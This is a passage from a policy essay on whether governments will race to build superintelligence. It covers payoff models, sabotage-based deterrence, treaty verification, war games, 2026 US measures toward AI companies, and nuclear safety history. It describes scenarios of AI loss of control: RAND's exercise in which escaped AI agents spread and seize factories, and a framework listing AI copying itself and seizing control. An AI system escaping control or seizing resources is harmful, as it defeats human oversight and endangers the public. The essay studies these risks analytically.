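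If the rival will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

The table in their paper reverses the unequal payoffs, giving 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races and 0 to the rival. This is almost certainly a slip, because restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, whereas their text describes a game in which each side should race if the other does.

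Changing a single payoff turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2, a state gets 12 rather than 10 by racing against a rival that restrains itself, and 1 rather than 0 by racing against a rival that races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each. Any payoff above 10 for racing alone has this effect. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how large this payoff is. People rate it high if they expect the winner to keep control of superintelligence and gain lasting security, and low if they expect the winner to start a war or lose control.

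The 11 per cent threshold also depends on how bad it is to be left behind. According to Katzke and Futerman, a government that cares above all about survival would regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is worth −100 and the other payoffs stay the same, a state must be 93 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it makes sense to do the same. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race is nearly as bad, and if it is worth −99, the threshold falls back to 11 per cent. But supporting that reply would take evidence about war and loss of control from outside the game.

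Real rivals are also unlikely to be equal. Roussel and colleagues include the size of the lead in their model of two states because the state that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. They calculate how bad various outcomes must be for a pause to be in each state's interest. A government could compare those thresholds with its own beliefs, but it would need another way to check whether those beliefs were right.

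### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed preventing a race through deterrence, which relies less on trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they predict that states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy concept of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying, then secretly tamper with a rival's training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, or bomb them. A government that expected this would have little reason to try.

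For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They also think states in a close race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, as in Katzke and Futerman's example.

The prisoner's dilemma above shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a state from racing. Suppose a state that races alone gets 12 if it succeeds, but its rival has a probability *q* of stopping it, after which both sides race on equal terms and get 1. Racing is then worth 12 − 11*q* on average. Restraint by both sides is worth 10, so sabotage deters racing if *q* is more than 2/11, or about 18 per cent. But if success is worth 100, *q* has to be more than about 91 per cent. Sabotage therefore has to be more reliable the more a state expects to gain from winning, and a decisive military advantage would be a very large gain.

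*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that sabotage could reliably prevent progress. It also objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor. A government can tell whether a missile has crossed its border, but it is less clear what it should count as a bid for dominance. Training a larger model might be one, or it might be an ordinary commercial project.

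To make deterrence more stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the two sides communicate and observe each other, develop better methods of sabotage, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than this plan allows for. Rendall and colleagues likewise point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often very inaccurate, so a state might strike a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

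*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that projects would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and carry out sabotage. Any government would find this balance hard to maintain, particularly as it would also want to stop its rivals from stealing the model. The paper also asks whether states could sabotage the same project repeatedly, since otherwise they would gain only a delay.

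*Against racing to AGI* adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who does not. Better chips and algorithms would probably make deterrence temporary. Deterrence could even make AI harder to control, because states would want systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed its rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power. Sabotage might also make AI harder to control more directly, if it corrupted a training run and the developers used the resulting system without noticing.

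The AI Frontiers article *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that building superintelligence would give states a reason to fight whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy. This is a good answer to critics who blame the policy for creating the danger, but it does not show that governments would know enough about each other's projects, or be able to sabotage them well enough, to keep the peace.

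### What verification would have to achieve

Under a treaty, each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. The arithmetic is the same as for sabotage, except that *q* is now the chance of detecting cheating in time to respond. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat unless it suspects the other, so inspections could miss a good deal of cheating and still give both sides enough confidence. If cheating could win a prize worth 100, though, inspections would have to catch it at least 91 per cent of the time.

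The monitoring needed to prove compliance with an arms control agreement can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspection was a sticking point in the failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that agreements on technology with both military and civilian uses are most promising when the uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not already embedded in a country's economy and armed forces.

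By both tests, AI in general is a poor candidate for arms control. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a better one, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because nobody depends on superintelligence yet, since it does not exist. To protect military secrets, a country could keep its large training clusters in separate buildings from the computers that run its military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could supplement the satellites.

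Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this would become harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites, or if better algorithms let them use fewer chips. Even when a data centre is clearly visible, observers may not be able to tell what its owners are training. Satellites would therefore be more useful for detecting new construction than for finding out whether an existing company had crossed a line.

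The result about information in *Racing to the Precipice* need not count against inspections, because the teams in that model learn how far ahead their rivals are and have no way to stop the race. Treaty inspectors could instead report only whether a country had broken the rules. That would build trust without telling either side how much safety it needed to sacrifice to win.

### War games

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, the teams divide up their research effort and choose two policies without knowing the others' choices. They can also act in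 secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. A team that deploys the most advanced kind of AI rolls to find out whether the AI is safe.

No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying that kind of AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually broke it. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Players who paused development at an earlier stage often avoided catastrophe, but the facilitators thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

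The facilitators of the games found that nationalisation was the most effective way to solve coordination problems, especially when combined with an international agreement. Players generally portrayed companies as less responsible than either government. But the American government partnered with companies more often than it took them over. The companies often kept the final decision about deployment, which would leave a real government without control over the most important decision in its own programme.

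These results are doubtful evidence of how real governments would behave. The facilitators designed the game themselves, mainly to teach people about AI's dangers, and made AI progress faster than they expected at the time. They completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so the findings rest partly on their memories. When there was a treaty, they could secretly ask each party whether it wanted to comply or defect, which may have encouraged defection. Teams also had reason to take risks near the end of a game, because delay might lose them the chance to win and a disaster would have no consequences outside the room.

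Most of the players were American or European, so the finding that "China" was at least as careful as the United States is evidence about how Westerners imagine China. Katzke and Futerman cite the attacks by runners-up as evidence that a real rival might strike first. The attacks show that the idea of striking first readily occurs to people who have thought about AI, but not that a president would risk nuclear war by doing so. The refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss, because at least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge and many players already worried about AI risk. Even so, 43 games under the same rules cannot show how often real governments would refuse to delay.

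*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that tested how officials might respond after control had failed. The think tank RAND ran the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff and the rest were analysts. They played members of the National Security Council in two-hour sessions.

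The game begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attack was carried out by uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories. In all four runs, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks. They could not easily do both, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis.

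The players also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but doubted that the government could do so or even knew where they all were. They discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but did not know which would work. Some thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

The exercise cannot show how likely an AI system is to escape, because the designers wrote the escape into the scenario. They also did not say that the agents came from a state project. But the exercise suggests one way rivalry could make a loss of control worse. Officials who expect China to attack may mistake an escaped system for a Chinese attack and start a war with the country whose help they most need.

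RAND's exercises have since grown larger. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in the series, describes ten sessions with 119 participants. The sessions dealt with people misusing AI to create biological threats and the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, rather than an AI system its operators could not stop.

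## What governments are building, buying and ordering

The war games began with governments already racing, so public records are better evidence of whether real governments have entered such a race. By December 2026 no major government had publicly announced a programme to build superintelligence. The United States was, however, running a large scientific AI programme and had ordered one company to cut off foreigners' access to its best models.

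The table places the main American measures and proposals on the scale of state involvement.

| Measure | Degree of state involvement | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Government sets the aims, companies supply tools | Scientific discovery |
| Pentagon contracts for AI | Purchasing | Military use of existing models |
| Model review, June 2026 | Voluntary review | Finding security risks before release |
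| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Compulsory limit on who may use a model | Keeping the models from foreign nationals |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Coordination of policy | American leadership in AI of all kinds |
| Request on cryptography, reported in December 2026 | Influence over a company's research | Slowing one line of work |
| Proposed federal stakes in AI companies | Part-ownership | Public ownership or a share of profits |

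### The Genesis Mission

On paper, the Genesis Mission looks the most like a state-led superintelligence project. Trump launched it in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which describes America as in a "race for global technology dominance" in AI. Administration officials compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme (McKenzie, 2025). Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is taking part.

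According to Tech Policy Press, the order directs the Energy Secretary to create a platform that connects computing resources, including the national laboratories' supercomputers. Researchers are to use it in six fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. LawAI, which studies AI law, says the platform will also include automated laboratories and scientific foundation models, which are large AI models for scientific work. The Department of Energy wants the platform to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. That goal is very ambitious, but a government could achieve it without building a superintelligence.

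The mission also spreads its money widely, whereas the Manhattan Project put its money into a few routes to one weapon. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, puts the total at $5 billion. The nuclear weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year, including 12 new ones in the larger second phase. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, puts those 12 awards at $159 million, or about $13 million each.

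The AI companies also continue to compete with each other while supplying the mission with products. Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others have promised the mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. In Aschenbrenner's consortium, these companies would instead merge their efforts under a government plan.

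The government could still redirect the platform later, when it would have more computing power and more experience running large AI projects. So far there is little sign of it doing so. After the first year, the mission's head, Darío Gil, was promoting an "Internet of Science" and denying reports that his office had diverted research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A government that thought it was building a decisive weapon would probably have found separate money for it.

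### From voluntary review to a compulsory order

Trump signed the order setting up the voluntary review of new models on June 2, 2026, without a ceremony. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he feared it would "get in the way of that lead" over China, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, saying that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

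This matters for the pursuit premise because a government can take part in a race without running any of the research. Trump clearly wanted to stay ahead of China, but he thought the way to do that was to leave the companies alone.

The June 2 order gave considerable discretion to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The director leads the process of deciding which models qualify for scrutiny. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute broadly welcomed the order, but told O'Brien that the government could use this power against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

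Ten days later, the administration used a compulsory power to order Anthropic, by letter, to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans.

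The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safety controls, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never to keep a product from all foreigners.

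On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. More than 100 companies and institutions would get it, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026), but officials did not explain how they would choose the recipients. Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public for the time being. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

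The directive governed who could use two finished models and left Anthropic to decide what to train next. It is consistent with a strategic aim of keeping an American lead by denying the technology to others, which a state can pursue without a project of its own.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The same company, Anthropic, had already fought the government over how the military could use its models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It still prohibited lethal autonomous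 warfare, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough, and mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought existing laws did not anticipate what AI could do in this area.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

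Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. On August 27, the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, failed to give it a proper hearing first, and broken the law on supply chain risks. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

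Hegseth's complaint about a veto is close to a fear of institutional loss of control. But Anthropic had little power over what the military did. Its restrictions were only contract terms that it could not enforce technically, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon was using the model.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act matters more for the pursuit premise, because lawyers see that act as a possible route to a central project. Hegseth's purpose was narrower. He wanted to use an existing model on his own terms, and did not propose to tell Anthropic what to build. He also chose the other punishment, so the case did not settle how far a president could go under the act. The court accepted that the Pentagon could buy from whichever AI company it liked, so although the ruling makes it harder to punish a company for speaking out, it would do little to stop a government from organising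 a project with willing companies.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. He wrote that its task is to coordinate the federal government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). His administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so we can't infer anything about the task force's goal from its name.

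Four officials lead the group. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter notes in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

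Trump did not say what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and Fortune's report on the launch mentions no budget. The group's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The group has started three tasks, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks, with a part on "model control and accountability". Michael is building a system through which companies can warn the government of breaches and other problems. Clayton will help run a working group on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

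The committee's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. So far it coordinates policy and collects warnings, and it has no laboratory. It brings together the intelligence services and the Pentagon, with direct access to the president. A president who wanted a state-led project would need something like this, but he would also need it for ordinary regulation.

### The request to pause cryptography research

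In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transactions and private messages. Any further work was to stay within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

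Anthropic and OpenAI responded with a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They described no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause.

A day later VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gave a fuller account. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish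 whether every company paused.

On December 8 the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). The disagreement may be partly about wording, since an agency could ask a company to move sensitive research into a small team without considering that a slowdown. The companies' statement at least confirms that officials had a say in what the public learned and when.

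If the reports are right, this is the closest the US government is known to have come to directing research at the leading companies. The government was also trying to hold a capability back. An intelligence agency has obvious uses for a code-breaking machine, but this one apparently worried more that a rival would steal the method. This is only limited evidence that states don't always pursue whatever gives them an advantage, because if the work continued in a small team close to the NSA, the agency could still gain the capability and keep it from everyone else.

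### Proposals for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials have also held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits, according to press reports cited in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Adam Thierer, who wrote the essay for the free-market think tank, opposes both ideas. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and thinks both lead to political control.

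Thierer's main argument is that in a market, many companies try different designs and business models, customers and investors find out which ones work, and new companies displace old ones. Officials who co-owned AI companies would have to decide in advance which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He expects this to reduce competition and innovation and to endanger free speech. He would rather address worries about AI with broad-based taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

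His argument is stronger against some ownership stakes than others. A government that took a share of the profits but no votes would not have to choose between technical approaches, while one with half the shares and seats on the board could hardly avoid doing so. Even then, a government that mainly wanted to share the wealth would have no particular reason to order the company to rush to build superintelligence, though it might become reluctant to slow down a company that was making it money.

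Thierer's argument is about prosperity and freedom, so he does not address whether a state would lose control of what it built. But if he is right about innovation, a central project that replaced competing companies would progress more slowly than they would, and a country that set one up to win a race might fall behind.

### China

China's government directs much more of its economy than the US government does, but its main AI plans focus on using the technology. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 added targets for the use of smart devices, agents and similar products to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. State-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60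 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in January 2025. On the scale of state involvement, this combines industrial planning with part-ownership.

In April 2023 the Politburo, which leads the Chinese Communist Party, called for attention to the development of AGI and to preventing risks. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so it may refer to systems like chatbots. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists the possibility of AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. The framework is not binding, but it describes technical loss of control in much the same way as Western researchers do.

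Whether China is racing to build superintelligence depends largely on whether company goals count or only government ones. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission assumed a race when it recommended an American crash programme in 2024, while Rendall and colleagues see little sign that Beijing is determined to build superintelligence. The founder of DeepSeek has said that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba named superintelligence as the goal. If company goals count, both countries are racing, but neither government has publicly started a programme aimed at superintelligence.

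The published plans are fairly good evidence of what Beijing wants its officials and companies to do, because a government can't direct a whole economy in secret. They are poor evidence about military research, and they can't show how Beijing would respond if it became convinced that Washington had started its own project, which is the situation that matters most in a trust dilemma.

### Britain and the European Union

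Britain is pursuing international oversight of AI rather than a state-led project. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a compact on human oversight and the disclosure of risks. The government's AI Security Institute also tests companies' models. But Britain gives up less through restraint than the United States would, because Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

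In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres where European companies and researchers could train advanced models. Public money would buy the computing power, and the users would mostly decide how to use it.

### What could be going on in secret

The public evidence only partly supports the premise that governments are pursuing superintelligence. American leaders treat AI as a source of strategic advantage, and in 2026 they intervened more and more forcefully in AI companies' affairs. But they did not set the companies' research goals or combine their work, and they have not published a plan to build superintelligence. This does not refute Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project in 2027 or 2028.

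Governments can hide a lot, though. The discussions about cryptography began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the "voluntary" review is partly compulsory, and officials have more power than the published order shows. The New York Times has also reported on a classified plan to spend $9 billion, largely on data centres for the intelligence agencies.

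A central project would be harder to hide than any of these, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman gave. The $9 billion plan also suggests that no such project exists yet. Officials reportedly wanted the plan because a shortage of chips threatened the agencies' ability to use AI tools in classified work. An intelligence service that can't get enough chips to run existing models is unlikely to have a secret cluster for training better ones, unless another part of the government is using the chips.

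A directed consortium would be much easier to conceal. The companies already have the chips and the staff, so the government would not have to build or move anything at first. It could begin with private requests to a few executives, like those the NSA reportedly made about cryptography. Satellite images would show the same data centres as before. Outsiders would probably learn of it from an employee, a court case or a budget dispute, perhaps months after it had begun. China has fewer independent courts and journalists to expose such an arrangement, so one there could stay hidden for longer.

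## Accidents, wrong predictions and safety devices in nuclear programmes

No state has yet had to control a superintelligence, but governments have kept nuclear weapons since 1945, mostly in secret and in competition with a rival. According to the conditions premise, control is most likely to fail in that setting. A bomb has no goals and cannot resist its operators, so this history provides little evidence about the control premise. It does show how states handle a dangerous technology they only partly understand. They made serious mistakes and came close to disaster several times, but there has been no known accidental nuclear detonation.

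### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. They spent much of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion makes light atomic nuclei fuse and release even more energy. Teller asked whether the same heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, fusion could spread around the world.

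Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled that they thought further experiments were necessary (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could react. He found it "just incredibly unlikely", he said in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him, and Konopinski later did a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

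The surviving version of the calculation is LA-602, a secret report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. Trinity, the first nuclear test, had taken place a year earlier, so the report can't be exactly what reassured the scientists beforehand. LA-602 compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. The fire can spread only if the gains are greater than the losses. Wherever Konopinski and his colleagues were unsure, they chose the assumption that made a spreading fire more likely. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react practically every time they collided hard enough. Even with these assumptions, the losses were always greater than the gains.

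They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. Its lowest value was only about 1.6, but that was for air at more than 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb with a volume of over 1,000 cubic metres, and even then another cooling effect would stop the reaction. Bethe (1946) explained in an article for the public that real bombs heated the air around them to about a million degrees. He calculated that even at 20 million degrees, his figure for the centre of a star, the likeliest reactions were too weak to sustain themselves by a factor of at least 10<sup>26</sup>. Stars also contain the same elements as air and water, and take millions or billions of years to burn them.

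The weak point was that, before the Trinity test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. LA-602 ended by calling further work "highly desirable". According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to take the measurements, which showed that fusion was even less likely than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the results mattered.

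### Compton's odds and the decision to go ahead

The often-repeated figure of three in a million for the risk of ignition comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. When a radiation physicist repeated the number in 1975, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations.

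Bethe is probably right that nobody calculated those odds. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, and gives no probability of disaster. But physicists can reasonably doubt whether a calculation is correct, and a number like Compton's might express such doubt. Teller used similar language in an interview for Web of Stories, saying that later measurements and calculations improved the wartime assurance of "one in a million" to one in many trillions. Bethe's wording also became firmer over the years. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

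The decision to go ahead was informal. A few physicists did the calculations and convinced one another, and the project continued. Some of them joked about the risk, and Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the test would set fire to the atmosphere. The flash lasted much longer than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

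Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists wanted the bomb to be safe because their country needed it. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was good enough. He suggests that, even within a secret project, the managers could have asked one team to make the best case against going ahead and another to study the problem independently.

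*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the scientists, arguing that some of the best physicists of their generation did the calculations and reviewed them together, and that it would have been negligent not to check. This is a good response to the charge of recklessness, but it doesn't address Ord's point about outside review. A secret AI project would have the same problem, since the people best able to judge whether a system was safe would mostly be the people building it.

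### Castle Bravo

Ord doubts the wartime calculation mainly because the same laboratory made a mistake 12 years later. On March 1, 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons (equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT) and thought it would be between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any US explosion. That was two and a half times the prediction and about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

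The designers misjudged how the lithium in the bomb's fuel would react. The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits the isotope lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses easily with deuterium. But lithium-6 was scarce. It made up only 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to add almost nothing to the explosion. However, a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium caused more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium in the bomb. Ord writes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

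The scientists understood fusion better in 1954 than in 1942, and they had spent much longer on the Castle Bravo calculation than on the wartime one. Ord argues that the chance of a major error should be below 1 per cent when human survival is at stake, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to believe the wartime calculation met that standard.

This is a good argument about how far to trust experts, but it does not show that Trinity was a real gamble. An error by a factor of two and a half would have made no difference to a margin of 10<sup>26</sup>. It is more worrying that the physicists could have overlooked a whole reaction, as Castle Bravo's designers did with lithium-7, because the resulting error could have been of any size. Bethe's comparison with the stars gave some protection against this, since it did not require a complete list of reactions. AI developers have no comparable natural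 example to show them how a superintelligence would behave.

A second wrong prediction endangered people more than the first. Planners believed that an explosion this large would carry most of its radioactive debris into the stratosphere, where it would stay until it was nearly harmless. They had some evidence for this. Investigators could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris from an earlier 10.4-megaton test, according to *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a history from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

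The planners built in several safety margins. They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout, although past experience suggested 6, included smaller particles than before, and widened the danger zone. But their model assumed that the column of debris stopped at the base of the stratosphere, and much of the dangerous fallout came from higher up, so the margins did not make the model safe.

Potentially lethal fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached islands more than 100 miles away. The authorities evacuated over 230 people from three atolls, including 28 American servicemen, and Rongelap became uninhabitable, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died that September. The archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the resulting outrage added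 to pressure for a ban on nuclear tests.

### Deaths at Los Alamos

The laboratory also lost three workers to criticality accidents, in which an unintended chain reaction starts in nuclear material. The burst of radiation can kill anyone close by, though there is no nuclear explosion. *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, which Los Alamos published in 2000, counts 60 of these accidents around the world.

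In August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to reflect neutrons back into it and bring it closer to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the stack and died within a month. The following May, Louis Slotin was lowering half of a beryllium shell over the same ball of plutonium, with only a screwdriver to hold the gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Seven other people were in the room. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and ran them by remote control.

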